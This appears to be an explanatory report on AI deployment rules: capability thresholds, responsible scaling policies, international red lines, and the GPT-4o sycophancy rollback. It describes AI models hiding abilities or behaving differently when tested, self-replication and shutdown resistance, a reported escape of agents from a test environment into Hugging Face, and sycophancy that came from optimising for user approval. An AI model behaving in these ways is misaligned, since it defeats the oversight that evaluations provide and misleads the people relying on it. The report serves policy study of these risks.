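# Evaluation-based rules for deploying AI models: red lines, capability thresholds and their weaknesses

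## How an evaluation result can decide whether a model is released

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and several have published rules that tie the results to decisions about release. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, so that the developer can judge whether it could cause serious harm or help a person to cause it. A deployment rule states in advance what the developer will do if an evaluation gives a certain result. The developer may promise to delay the release, restrict it to certain customers, or add safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as filters on dangerous requests or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer usually sets out its rules in a safety framework, a public document that covers its thresholds, tests and safeguards.

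*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) compared such tests with the risk assessments that food, drugs, airliners and cars go through. Unlike the makers of those products, AI developers do not choose all of their models' abilities. They train a general-purpose model on a large body of data and find out afterwards what it has learned. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket boost.

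An evaluation can test whether a model is able to do extreme harm or whether it tends to do so. Deployment rules are mostly based on ability, because a malicious user can direct a capable model to do harm, even one with no tendency to cause it. Developers also cannot rely on having trained the model to refuse. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) assumed that anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove that training for less than 1% of the original training cost.

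### The five parts of a rule

A complete rule specifies the harm feared, the test, the cut-off, the required action, and who decides and when. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He considers the risk that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The person it advises has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. Many real rules are vaguer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for not specifying whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert, even though this can change the test result.

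In the ideal test, researchers would give such people basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a particular weapon, and compare them with a control group that didn't have the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can ask volunteers to attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute for the pathogen, but this is slow and expensive. More often, at least when Karnofsky wrote, they asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

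These quick tests are designed to be easier than the real task. If a model fails one, the developer can argue that it would also fail as an adviser, and so conclude with enough confidence that it has not reached the threshold. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it, since a model may answer questions well and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Easy tests therefore become less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes, the developer has to pay for a harder test or act as though the model had reached the threshold.

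Karnofsky suggests setting the cut-off at a chance of success above roughly 10%. A cut-off also needs a baseline, because the concern is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, most frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems. If each model is only a little more helpful than the one before, no single release looks like a large step, even when the total increase across releases is large. To prevent this, some developers use a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's 2023 baseline excluded other companies' language models.

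In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop even a determined user from getting weapons advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Secure storage matters because some of the danger comes before release. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the company's own staff may already be using it, which is called internal deployment. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR therefore asks developers who cannot prevent misuse to withhold a model from internal users too.

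Someone must then read the result and act on it, and this step is often the least developed part of a framework. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a fixed timetable for tests, named an officer to carry it out, and required results to be reported to the board. Such provisions are less consistent across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that company frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

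### The rule as a formula

The test, the cut-off and the action fit into one line:

**If S ≥ T − B, then Y before release.**

*S* is the model's score on the test. *T* is the cut-off, the score at which the developer believes the model would have the dangerous ability. *B* is the safety buffer, which is how far below *T* the score that triggers action is set. *Y* is the safeguards. Suppose a developer sets *T* at 80 points and *B* at 20, so that the safeguards are required from 60 points. A model that scores 65 then needs them, even though nobody claims that it is dangerous yet.

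One reason for the buffer is that *S* is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The model may do better with different prompts, more tools or further training, and the testers may not have found the best combination. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when they prompted it to reason step by step.

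The other reason for a buffer is that developers test at intervals while the model keeps improving. To account for this, Anthropic in 2023 measured its buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed for tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin, and promised to test after every fourfold increase.

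Suppose the danger begins at *C*. In the worst case, a model is just short of *C*/6 when tested and passes as safe. The next test comes at four times that amount, or two thirds of *C*. The alarm goes off there, and the model would have to grow by a further factor of 1.5 to reach *C*, which leaves the evaluators room to finish their work. With a test only after every eightfold increase, the same model could have reached 1.33 *C*, past the danger point, before it was tested again. This assumes that Anthropic could tell where *C* lay, and the company acknowledged that it could not truly put an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

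A larger buffer is safer but produces more false alarms. METR acknowledged this weakness at the outset, saying the science was too new for anyone to be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. Anthropic's policy let the company write new tests, amend the policy and continue training if a test triggered and the company then concluded that the test had been too cautious. This provision is sensible while the science is immature, but it gives the company back some of the discretion that the rule had taken away, at the moment when a pause would hurt it most.

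### What the limit can measure

A developer or regulator can set the cut-off on something other than a test score. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three options, ordered by their distance from actual harm: training compute, capabilities and risk. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is a rough guide to its capabilities, which are in turn an imperfect guide to risk. A red line, by contrast, is a prohibition, and whoever draws it still needs a way to tell when someone has crossed it.

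| Type of limit | What it measures | How directly it tracks harm | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | Number of calculations used in training | Very indirectly: a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless | A first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, as shown by tests | Fairly directly, though harm also depends on who has access and how well society can defend itself | The trigger for safeguards or a halt |
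| Risk threshold | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Most directly in principle, but the estimates are unreliable | A basis for setting capability thresholds |
| Red line | Nothing by itself: it names a behaviour, ability or use to prohibit outright | Depends on what it prohibits and whether anyone can detect it | An outright ban |

Compute thresholds suit lawmakers because a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. The weakness of a compute threshold is that better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Risk thresholds are already used in aviation, where regulators can draw on long records of failures, but AI has no such record.

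Capability thresholds have become the usual choice because they fall between the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, calls them an "effective compromise". Koessler and colleagues, who write from outside the industry, largely agree. They recommend that companies define an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

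The use of these terms varies. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for limits it defined by capability. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with many co-authors, recommended commitments that take effect when developers find "red-line capabilities" in a model. A red line in that sense triggers a rule and is not necessarily a permanent ban.

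### Where the idea came from

Shevlane and colleagues published their proposal in May 2023, in a paper whose twenty-one authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to evaluate smaller models before a large training run, then evaluate the large model at intervals during the run, before deployment, and again afterwards as users found new ways to use it. Worrying results should lead a developer to delay or pause training, or to change its plans for release. They left open how strictly developers would have to follow the results, writing that evaluations would feed into risk assessments, which would "inform (or bind)" the decisions.

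The binding version came on 19 September that year, when Anthropic issued the first responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, a developer specifies the abilities it can handle safely with its current protections and the conditions under which it would stop. Anthropic credited the approach to METR, then called ARC Evals, which had been developing the idea and gave it its name. A week later METR published its own account, with five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. This division differs slightly from the one above because METR separates the protections a model needs from what the developer does when they are not ready.

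OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Karnofsky's paper that September gave a general account of the "if-then commitment", a promise that if a model has ability X, safeguards Y will be in place before work continues. He hoped that governments as well as companies would make such commitments.

In its latest count, from December 2025, METR found twelve developers with a published framework. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds and nine state conditions for halting deployment, but only eight do both, as such a framework is supposed to. Magic's lacks conditions for halting deployment, and Naver's lacks thresholds. Six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

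### The case for deciding in advance

Supporters expect several benefits from fixing the rule before the result is known. When Karnofsky wrote, he thought even the best models were not close to the threshold in his example, so these were predictions about how companies would behave under pressure they had not yet felt. The cases from 2025 and 2026 are the first real test of those predictions.

The main argument for setting limits in advance is that by the time a model is ready for its final tests, the developer has spent heavily on it and competitors may be about to release theirs. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that a limit set beforehand makes this harder. Some early proposals also tried to reduce the pressure to release. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to promise customers or investors a release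 date, and Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Pressure to release a model can still affect the decision in two ways. A company can change a rule that it wrote itself. METR's index *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. A company can also keep the rule and try to influence the measurement. Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit on risk gives companies a stronger reason to produce low risk estimates, and the same temptation presumably applies to test scores.

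A published rule should also let outsiders check whether the developer followed it. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found their commitments too vague for readers to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its promises. The median framework scored 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%. Numerical cut-offs would help, but of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, only those of xAI and Magic rely heavily on them.

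A rule gives a company's engineers a target. People who design evaluations know which ability to detect, and security staff know what to build and roughly by when. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have its next level of safeguards ready in time. This is probably the best supported of the claims, though a target can also misdirect effort. If a company sets its thresholds for hacking and for persuasion at different levels of underlying risk, it will put too much effort into one and neglect the other. Developers may also train models to pass the tests without making them safer, which Shevlane and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

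Evaluation-based rules might also serve as a common reference point. METR argued that people who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry premature can accept the same rule, because it stops development only if the dangerous ability appears. Rivals could copy and criticise each other's rules, and regulators could adopt whatever proved workable. Anthropic said in 2023 that it hoped its policy would be useful to policymakers and other companies.

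A careful company that pauses may be overtaken by competitors, so both METR and Karnofsky would allow an escape clause for that situation. METR's condition is that a developer using the clause should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe.

Even a well-made rule covers only the harms its writers anticipated. Karnofsky accepts that such rules suit dangers that come as a few distinct catastrophes and can be prevented beforehand. Where harm builds up through many smaller incidents, he thinks developers may do better to watch for problems and respond than to commit to rules in advance.

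## International calls for red lines and the difficulty of testing for them

A company that writes its own safety framework chooses its own limits. Since 2024, scientists, governments and campaigners have proposed limits, usually called red lines, that would apply to every developer. They have found it fairly easy to agree on what AI should never do, but much harder to say how anyone would find out that a model had crossed a line.

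### The Beijing statement, March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading scientists from China and the West. At their second meeting, in Beijing, the participants drew up five red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication or improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
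- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out an attack on its own that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

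The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs Fu Ying. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

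The signatories wanted developers to have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. They also wanted researchers to work out how to test for each line before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing it. Later in 2024, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS meeting in Venice, added that developers should demonstrate this to their national authorities.

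By the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the participants were focused on more immediate dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that, within a year, attackers with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of states. They were also still asking for robust ways to evaluate models, more than two years after the Beijing meeting.

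### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

Two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. They included the US companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Each company promised to define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

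Under the Seoul text, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and the text itself lists no red lines. Companies may base their thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. They agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

Because the Seoul commitments include the words "unless adequately mitigated," a company may release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards keep the risk low enough. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to have certain abilities at all.

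At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' promises led to the frameworks that METR has counted, though these have gaps and some signatories are missing. Sixteen months after the governments' promise, campaigners were still asking for shared thresholds.

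### The Global Call and the Athens report

In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, former Irish president Mary Robinson and some senior staff of AI companies, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

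The organisers chose not to endorse particular lines, and offered examples instead. Some concern what people do with AI:

- giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing an AI system off as a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion

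Other proposed red lines concern the systems themselves. They would prohibit the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, the deployment of systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and the development of systems that can replicate themselves without authorisation or that people cannot immediately shut down. The call left the list open, which probably made it easier to sign but postponed defining the red lines.

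Some of that work began on 4 December 2025, when 76 experts from 16 countries met behind closed doors at the Athens Roundtable conference in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026, describes what they discussed. It has no signatories, and the red lines it describes are ideas that had notable support but not full consensus.

| Area | Examples of lines the participants discussed |
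|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No encouragement of self-harm; no release of systems that can shift beliefs on a scale that threatens people's autonomy |
| Loss of control | No system that updates its own weights in real time; no direct access to the hardware it runs on or to large financial services |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No instructions or molecular designs that could help someone make such weapons |
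| Hacking | No deployment of models able to exchange hidden coded messages; strict limits on access to sensitive data |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not execute them without a person |
| Weapons and military escalation | A person must confirm any lethal attack; no AI system able to launch nuclear weapons by itself |
| Human rights and justice | No AI decisions on criminal sentences; no profiling of people by political belief |

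The participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty would be a mistake. They preferred to put red lines into government purchasing rules, regulations for particular industries and existing international law. Many warned that the lines could become purely symbolic unless someone had the technical means to verify them.

### What governments did by late 2026

The organisers of the *Global Call* had suggested that governments endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. Governments could then begin negotiations by December, through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing states. The organisers' account of progress up to the summer lists six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no new red line that governments had adopted.

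In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat told the assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published the following month, contains the argument that rapid progress may only become politically possible in a crisis. In July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The calls for action grew louder afterwards:

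- On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked governments to agree on red lines and set up independent verification, as reported in Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).
- Later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
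- On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes.

None of this changed the American position. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines and common ways to evaluate risk, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want middle powers to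 establish red lines around a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

### Lines on use, behaviour and ability

The proposals mix three kinds of line, and each needs different evidence.

| Kind of line | What it prohibits | Example | How to find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Something people do with AI | Giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons | Inspect the organisation that uses the system |
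| Behaviour | Something a system does | Acting to gain undue power | Watch the system, in tests or in service |
| Ability | Something a system could do if someone told it to | Copying itself without human help | Give the system the task and as much help as is realistic |

Testing a model can check only red lines on its behaviour and ability. It can't show whether a military has connected the model to a weapon. Even an on-site inspector may struggle to check how a model is used, because, as the Athens participants pointed out, it is hard to tell whether a human overseer is reviewing a machine's decisions or simply approving them all.

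The *Global Call* groups behaviour and ability together under "behaviors", but the tests for them fail in different ways. Testers who see a model seeking power have found a breach, but they learn much less from not seeing it, because the model may act differently when it recognises a test. In an ability test, they ask the model directly to do the dangerous task. If it fails, it may be unable to do the task, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability, or it may have held back.

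Governments have come closest to agreement on red lines for how AI is used. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. OKDIARIO's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that the General Assembly backed a resolution on human supervision of nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly. In November 2026 countries extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Better model evaluations would do little to enforce any of these agreements.

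### From a prohibition to a test: autonomous replication

The red line on replication looks like one of the easier ones to test. Suppose a regulator wants to enforce it, leaving self-improvement aside. The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

The regulator first needs a threat scenario. An AI agent with access to its own weights and a command line might be able to copy the weights with a single command, and this alone would harm nobody. The danger is presumably a copy that keeps running where the developer can't stop it. The regulator must decide whether the model starts with access to its weights or has to steal them, whether it has money or must earn some, and whether people can help it. The Athens participants warned that a model might persuade or manipulate people into getting resources for it. The Beijing red line covers copying without human "approval and assistance",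 and it is unclear whether help from someone the model has tricked would count as assistance.

Next, the testers turn the scenario into tasks. They might choose five: obtain the weights, get money, rent a server, start the copy, and keep it running when someone tries to shut it down. They can't safely let a model escape, so they build an imitation bank and cloud provider, which may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. They also have to tell the model to attempt the tasks, so the result will show whether it can copy itself, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

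The testers then have to turn the results into a score. If the model succeeds at each task 60% of the time, its average score is 60%. But a real escape requires all five steps, and if success at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing the chain is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the model can try twenty times, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − (1 − 0.078)²⁰, or about 80%. The testers could report any of these numbers from the same results. The 8% figure is the relevant one if staff would notice the first failed attempt and shut the model down, but even 80% may be too low if thousands of copies are working with little supervision.

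The cut-off is also a problem because the Beijing line, read literally, allows no successes, and no number of tests can prove that a model will never succeed. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, a developer needs 29 complete attempts without a success. It needs 59 for a rate below 5% and 299 for a rate below 1%.

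If the regulator decides that the danger begins at a 10% success rate and adds a safety buffer of five percentage points, the developer must show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time. That takes 59 failed attempts in a row. Someone has to justify the 10%, the buffer and the 95% confidence level, and the result holds only for the tools and instructions used in the test.

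Finally, the regulator has to decide what happens when a result is above the cut-off. The organisers of the *Global Call* suggest prohibiting developers from building or deploying self-replicating systems. But testers can only find the ability in a model that already exists, so the developer will have crossed the line before they find it. The regulator could then order the developer to delete the model, retrain it or keep it secure. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer could still release the same model if it judged its safeguards good enough.

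The organisers describe company frameworks as red lines that developers have begun to put into practice. They cite OpenAI's rule that development of a model with a critical level of hacking ability must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This conditional halt is much weaker than a prohibition that applies under any circumstances.

### Who should decide what is safe enough

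At present the developer usually makes all these choices. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that "private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'", since everyone bears the risk. They compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers can't be the sole judges of their own products. They also report that experts in one survey rated intolerable risk thresholds highly, but note that the thresholds may work only if legitimate third parties identify them.

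One white paper defines an intolerable risk threshold as a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. It recommends thresholds in eight areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. Its general recommendations include leaving a margin of safety for uncertainty and setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups.

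They want governments, universities and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as check the results. They don't count industry bodies as independent if leading developers provide nearly all the funding. They wrote that the matter was urgent because models were already approaching the companies' own limits. Google had reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revised version might reach the full threshold within months.

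Independent experts would face the same choices as the developer in the replication example, and might disagree about them, but they would not lose money if their answer delayed a release. Their independence matters most when the evidence supports several answers, as when one set of results can yield a score of 8%, 60% or 80%. It helps less with some of the eight areas. Socioeconomic disruption, for instance, depends on how millions of people use many models, so no test of a single model can measure it.

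### Objections and replies

One objection is that the lines are too vague to enforce. Four of the five Beijing lines depend on an undefined word: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently". The replication line has no such word, but a regulator would still have to make all the choices described above. The Athens participants could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation. They also noted that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary.

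The campaign's organisers reply that scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. The Athens participants made more concrete suggestions, including controlled studies to measure uplift and common testing standards to make results comparable between countries. For chemical and biological weapons, several would rely on existing treaties, which already define what is forbidden. These suggestions are much more convincing for weapons and hacking, where there is a definite task to test, than for manipulation, where the harm is often delayed and differs from person to person.

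Enforcement is a harder problem. The organisers propose a treaty, national laws to implement it and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles, and that countries agreed a ban on landmines without the largest military powers. Neither precedent fits AI well. Inspectors can measure a chemical stockpile directly, but they would have to infer a model's abilities from tests, and its weights can be copied. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where many of the leading developers are based. The Athens participants considered cooperation between the two countries necessary for any universal red line on loss of control.

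Countries outside that rivalry have some leverage because AI companies want their customers. The Beijing signatories proposed making market access depend on safety rules, and LaForge and Orr now urge middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to set such conditions together. They could do this without permission from the United States or China. The approach could fail if companies withdrew from the stricter markets, as some in London feared, though leaving a large group of countries would be costly.

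A sceptic could also object that governments will only accept red lines too remote to affect anyone. The organisers come close to conceding this when they call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. They reply that limits must be in place before the danger arrives, and that little time is left. Events have since weakened the objection, at least for hacking. In March 2024, an AI system that could carry out a serious cyberattack on its own was still a future risk. By September 2026, the UN's scientific panel was describing how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Whether the agents crossed the Beijing line depends on whether the break-in caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the signatories never said how much harm that was.

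## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people excessively. Although flattery is a very different problem from bioweapons or hacking, outsiders can see how the model passed the company's tests and still went wrong, because OpenAI later described which checks it had run and why it released the update.

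Researchers call the fault sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model not only praised users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI linked this behaviour to risks to mental health and to people relying on the model emotionally. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

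The fault came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In its second account, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial, but it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

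### What the checks showed

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
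| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but OpenAI runs these before the live comparison, so the model presumably passed |
| Live comparison (A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The testers' doubts were vague. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few people's sense that something was wrong. It released the update, mainly because users in the live comparison had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

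The choice is understandable, because a tester who can't name the defect has little evidence to weigh against a favourable score, and OpenAI's process didn't give that tester a veto. Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they mostly covered people who intend harm, but a sycophantic model can also harm someone with no bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block releases.

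OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

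### A harm with no test

This was a coverage failure. None of OpenAI's tests measured sycophancy, the harm in question, so no cut-off or safety buffer, however strict, could have stopped the update.

OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had never turned any of this into a test that counted in its launch decisions.

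Even so, the live comparison might have caught the problem if it had measured something else. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and the comparison. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High user ratings are less useful as evidence once a model has been trained to earn them, because they may show only that the training worked.

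Suppose a user's approval of an answer is the sum of its scores for usefulness and flattery. In this invented example, the old model scores 60 for usefulness and 5 for flattery, a total of 65, and the new model scores 57 and 15, a total of 72. The new model gains seven points on a test of approval, although it is less useful and three times as flattering. Testing with more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new model is better.

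### What can block a launch now

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch.
- It would block a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when the live comparison looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model and comment on it before the general release.
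- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' judgement changes the most, because people can now stop a release even when all its test results are good. That is probably the only way to catch a fault nobody has built a test for. But the promise is less precise than a rule should be. OpenAI did not say how serious a doubt has to be or whose doubt is enough, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had kept its promise. The tests for sycophancy are easier to check, but they cover only a fault OpenAI already knows about.

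### Keeping the test away from the developers

A year before the GPT-4o update, researchers at Google described a partial remedy for Goodhart's law in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024). Google DeepMind divided the tests of its Gemini models into two kinds.

Developers can run development evaluations as often as they like to compare successive versions of a model and correct problems. A separate team runs assurance evaluations on the most important safety subjects to inform the people deciding whether to release the model. Developers cannot see the prompts for these evaluations, so they can't tune the model to them, and the prompts are less likely to end up in its training data. Before the first Gemini release, the senior staff who review release decisions also met to learn how to interpret the results they were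 about to receive.

Hidden prompts would have helped OpenAI only if the assurance team had measured the right thing, because a secret test of whether users like the answers would still have favoured a flattering model. Secrecy is also less useful against a model that can recognise a test. Separating the teams works best when the assurance team has its own idea of what could go wrong and can choose its own measures.

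Weidinger and colleagues also describe methods that are more relevant to the GPT-4o problem. Human testers adapted to what Gemini wrote during a conversation, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. The researchers also recommend experiments on the people who use a model, for example to test whether a false answer misleads them. This kind of study suits sycophancy because much of the harm depends on what the user goes on to believe or do.

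### xAI's two numbers and the Grok images

xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, had the kind of numerical rule that most safety frameworks lack. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

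Anyone who knows the results can check these conditions, but the conditions are lenient. A model could lie in 49% of the MASK tests and still pass. If every attempt at a restricted question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one. A post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, called the thresholds "near-meaningless" and pointed out that xAI had not said whether it met the first one.

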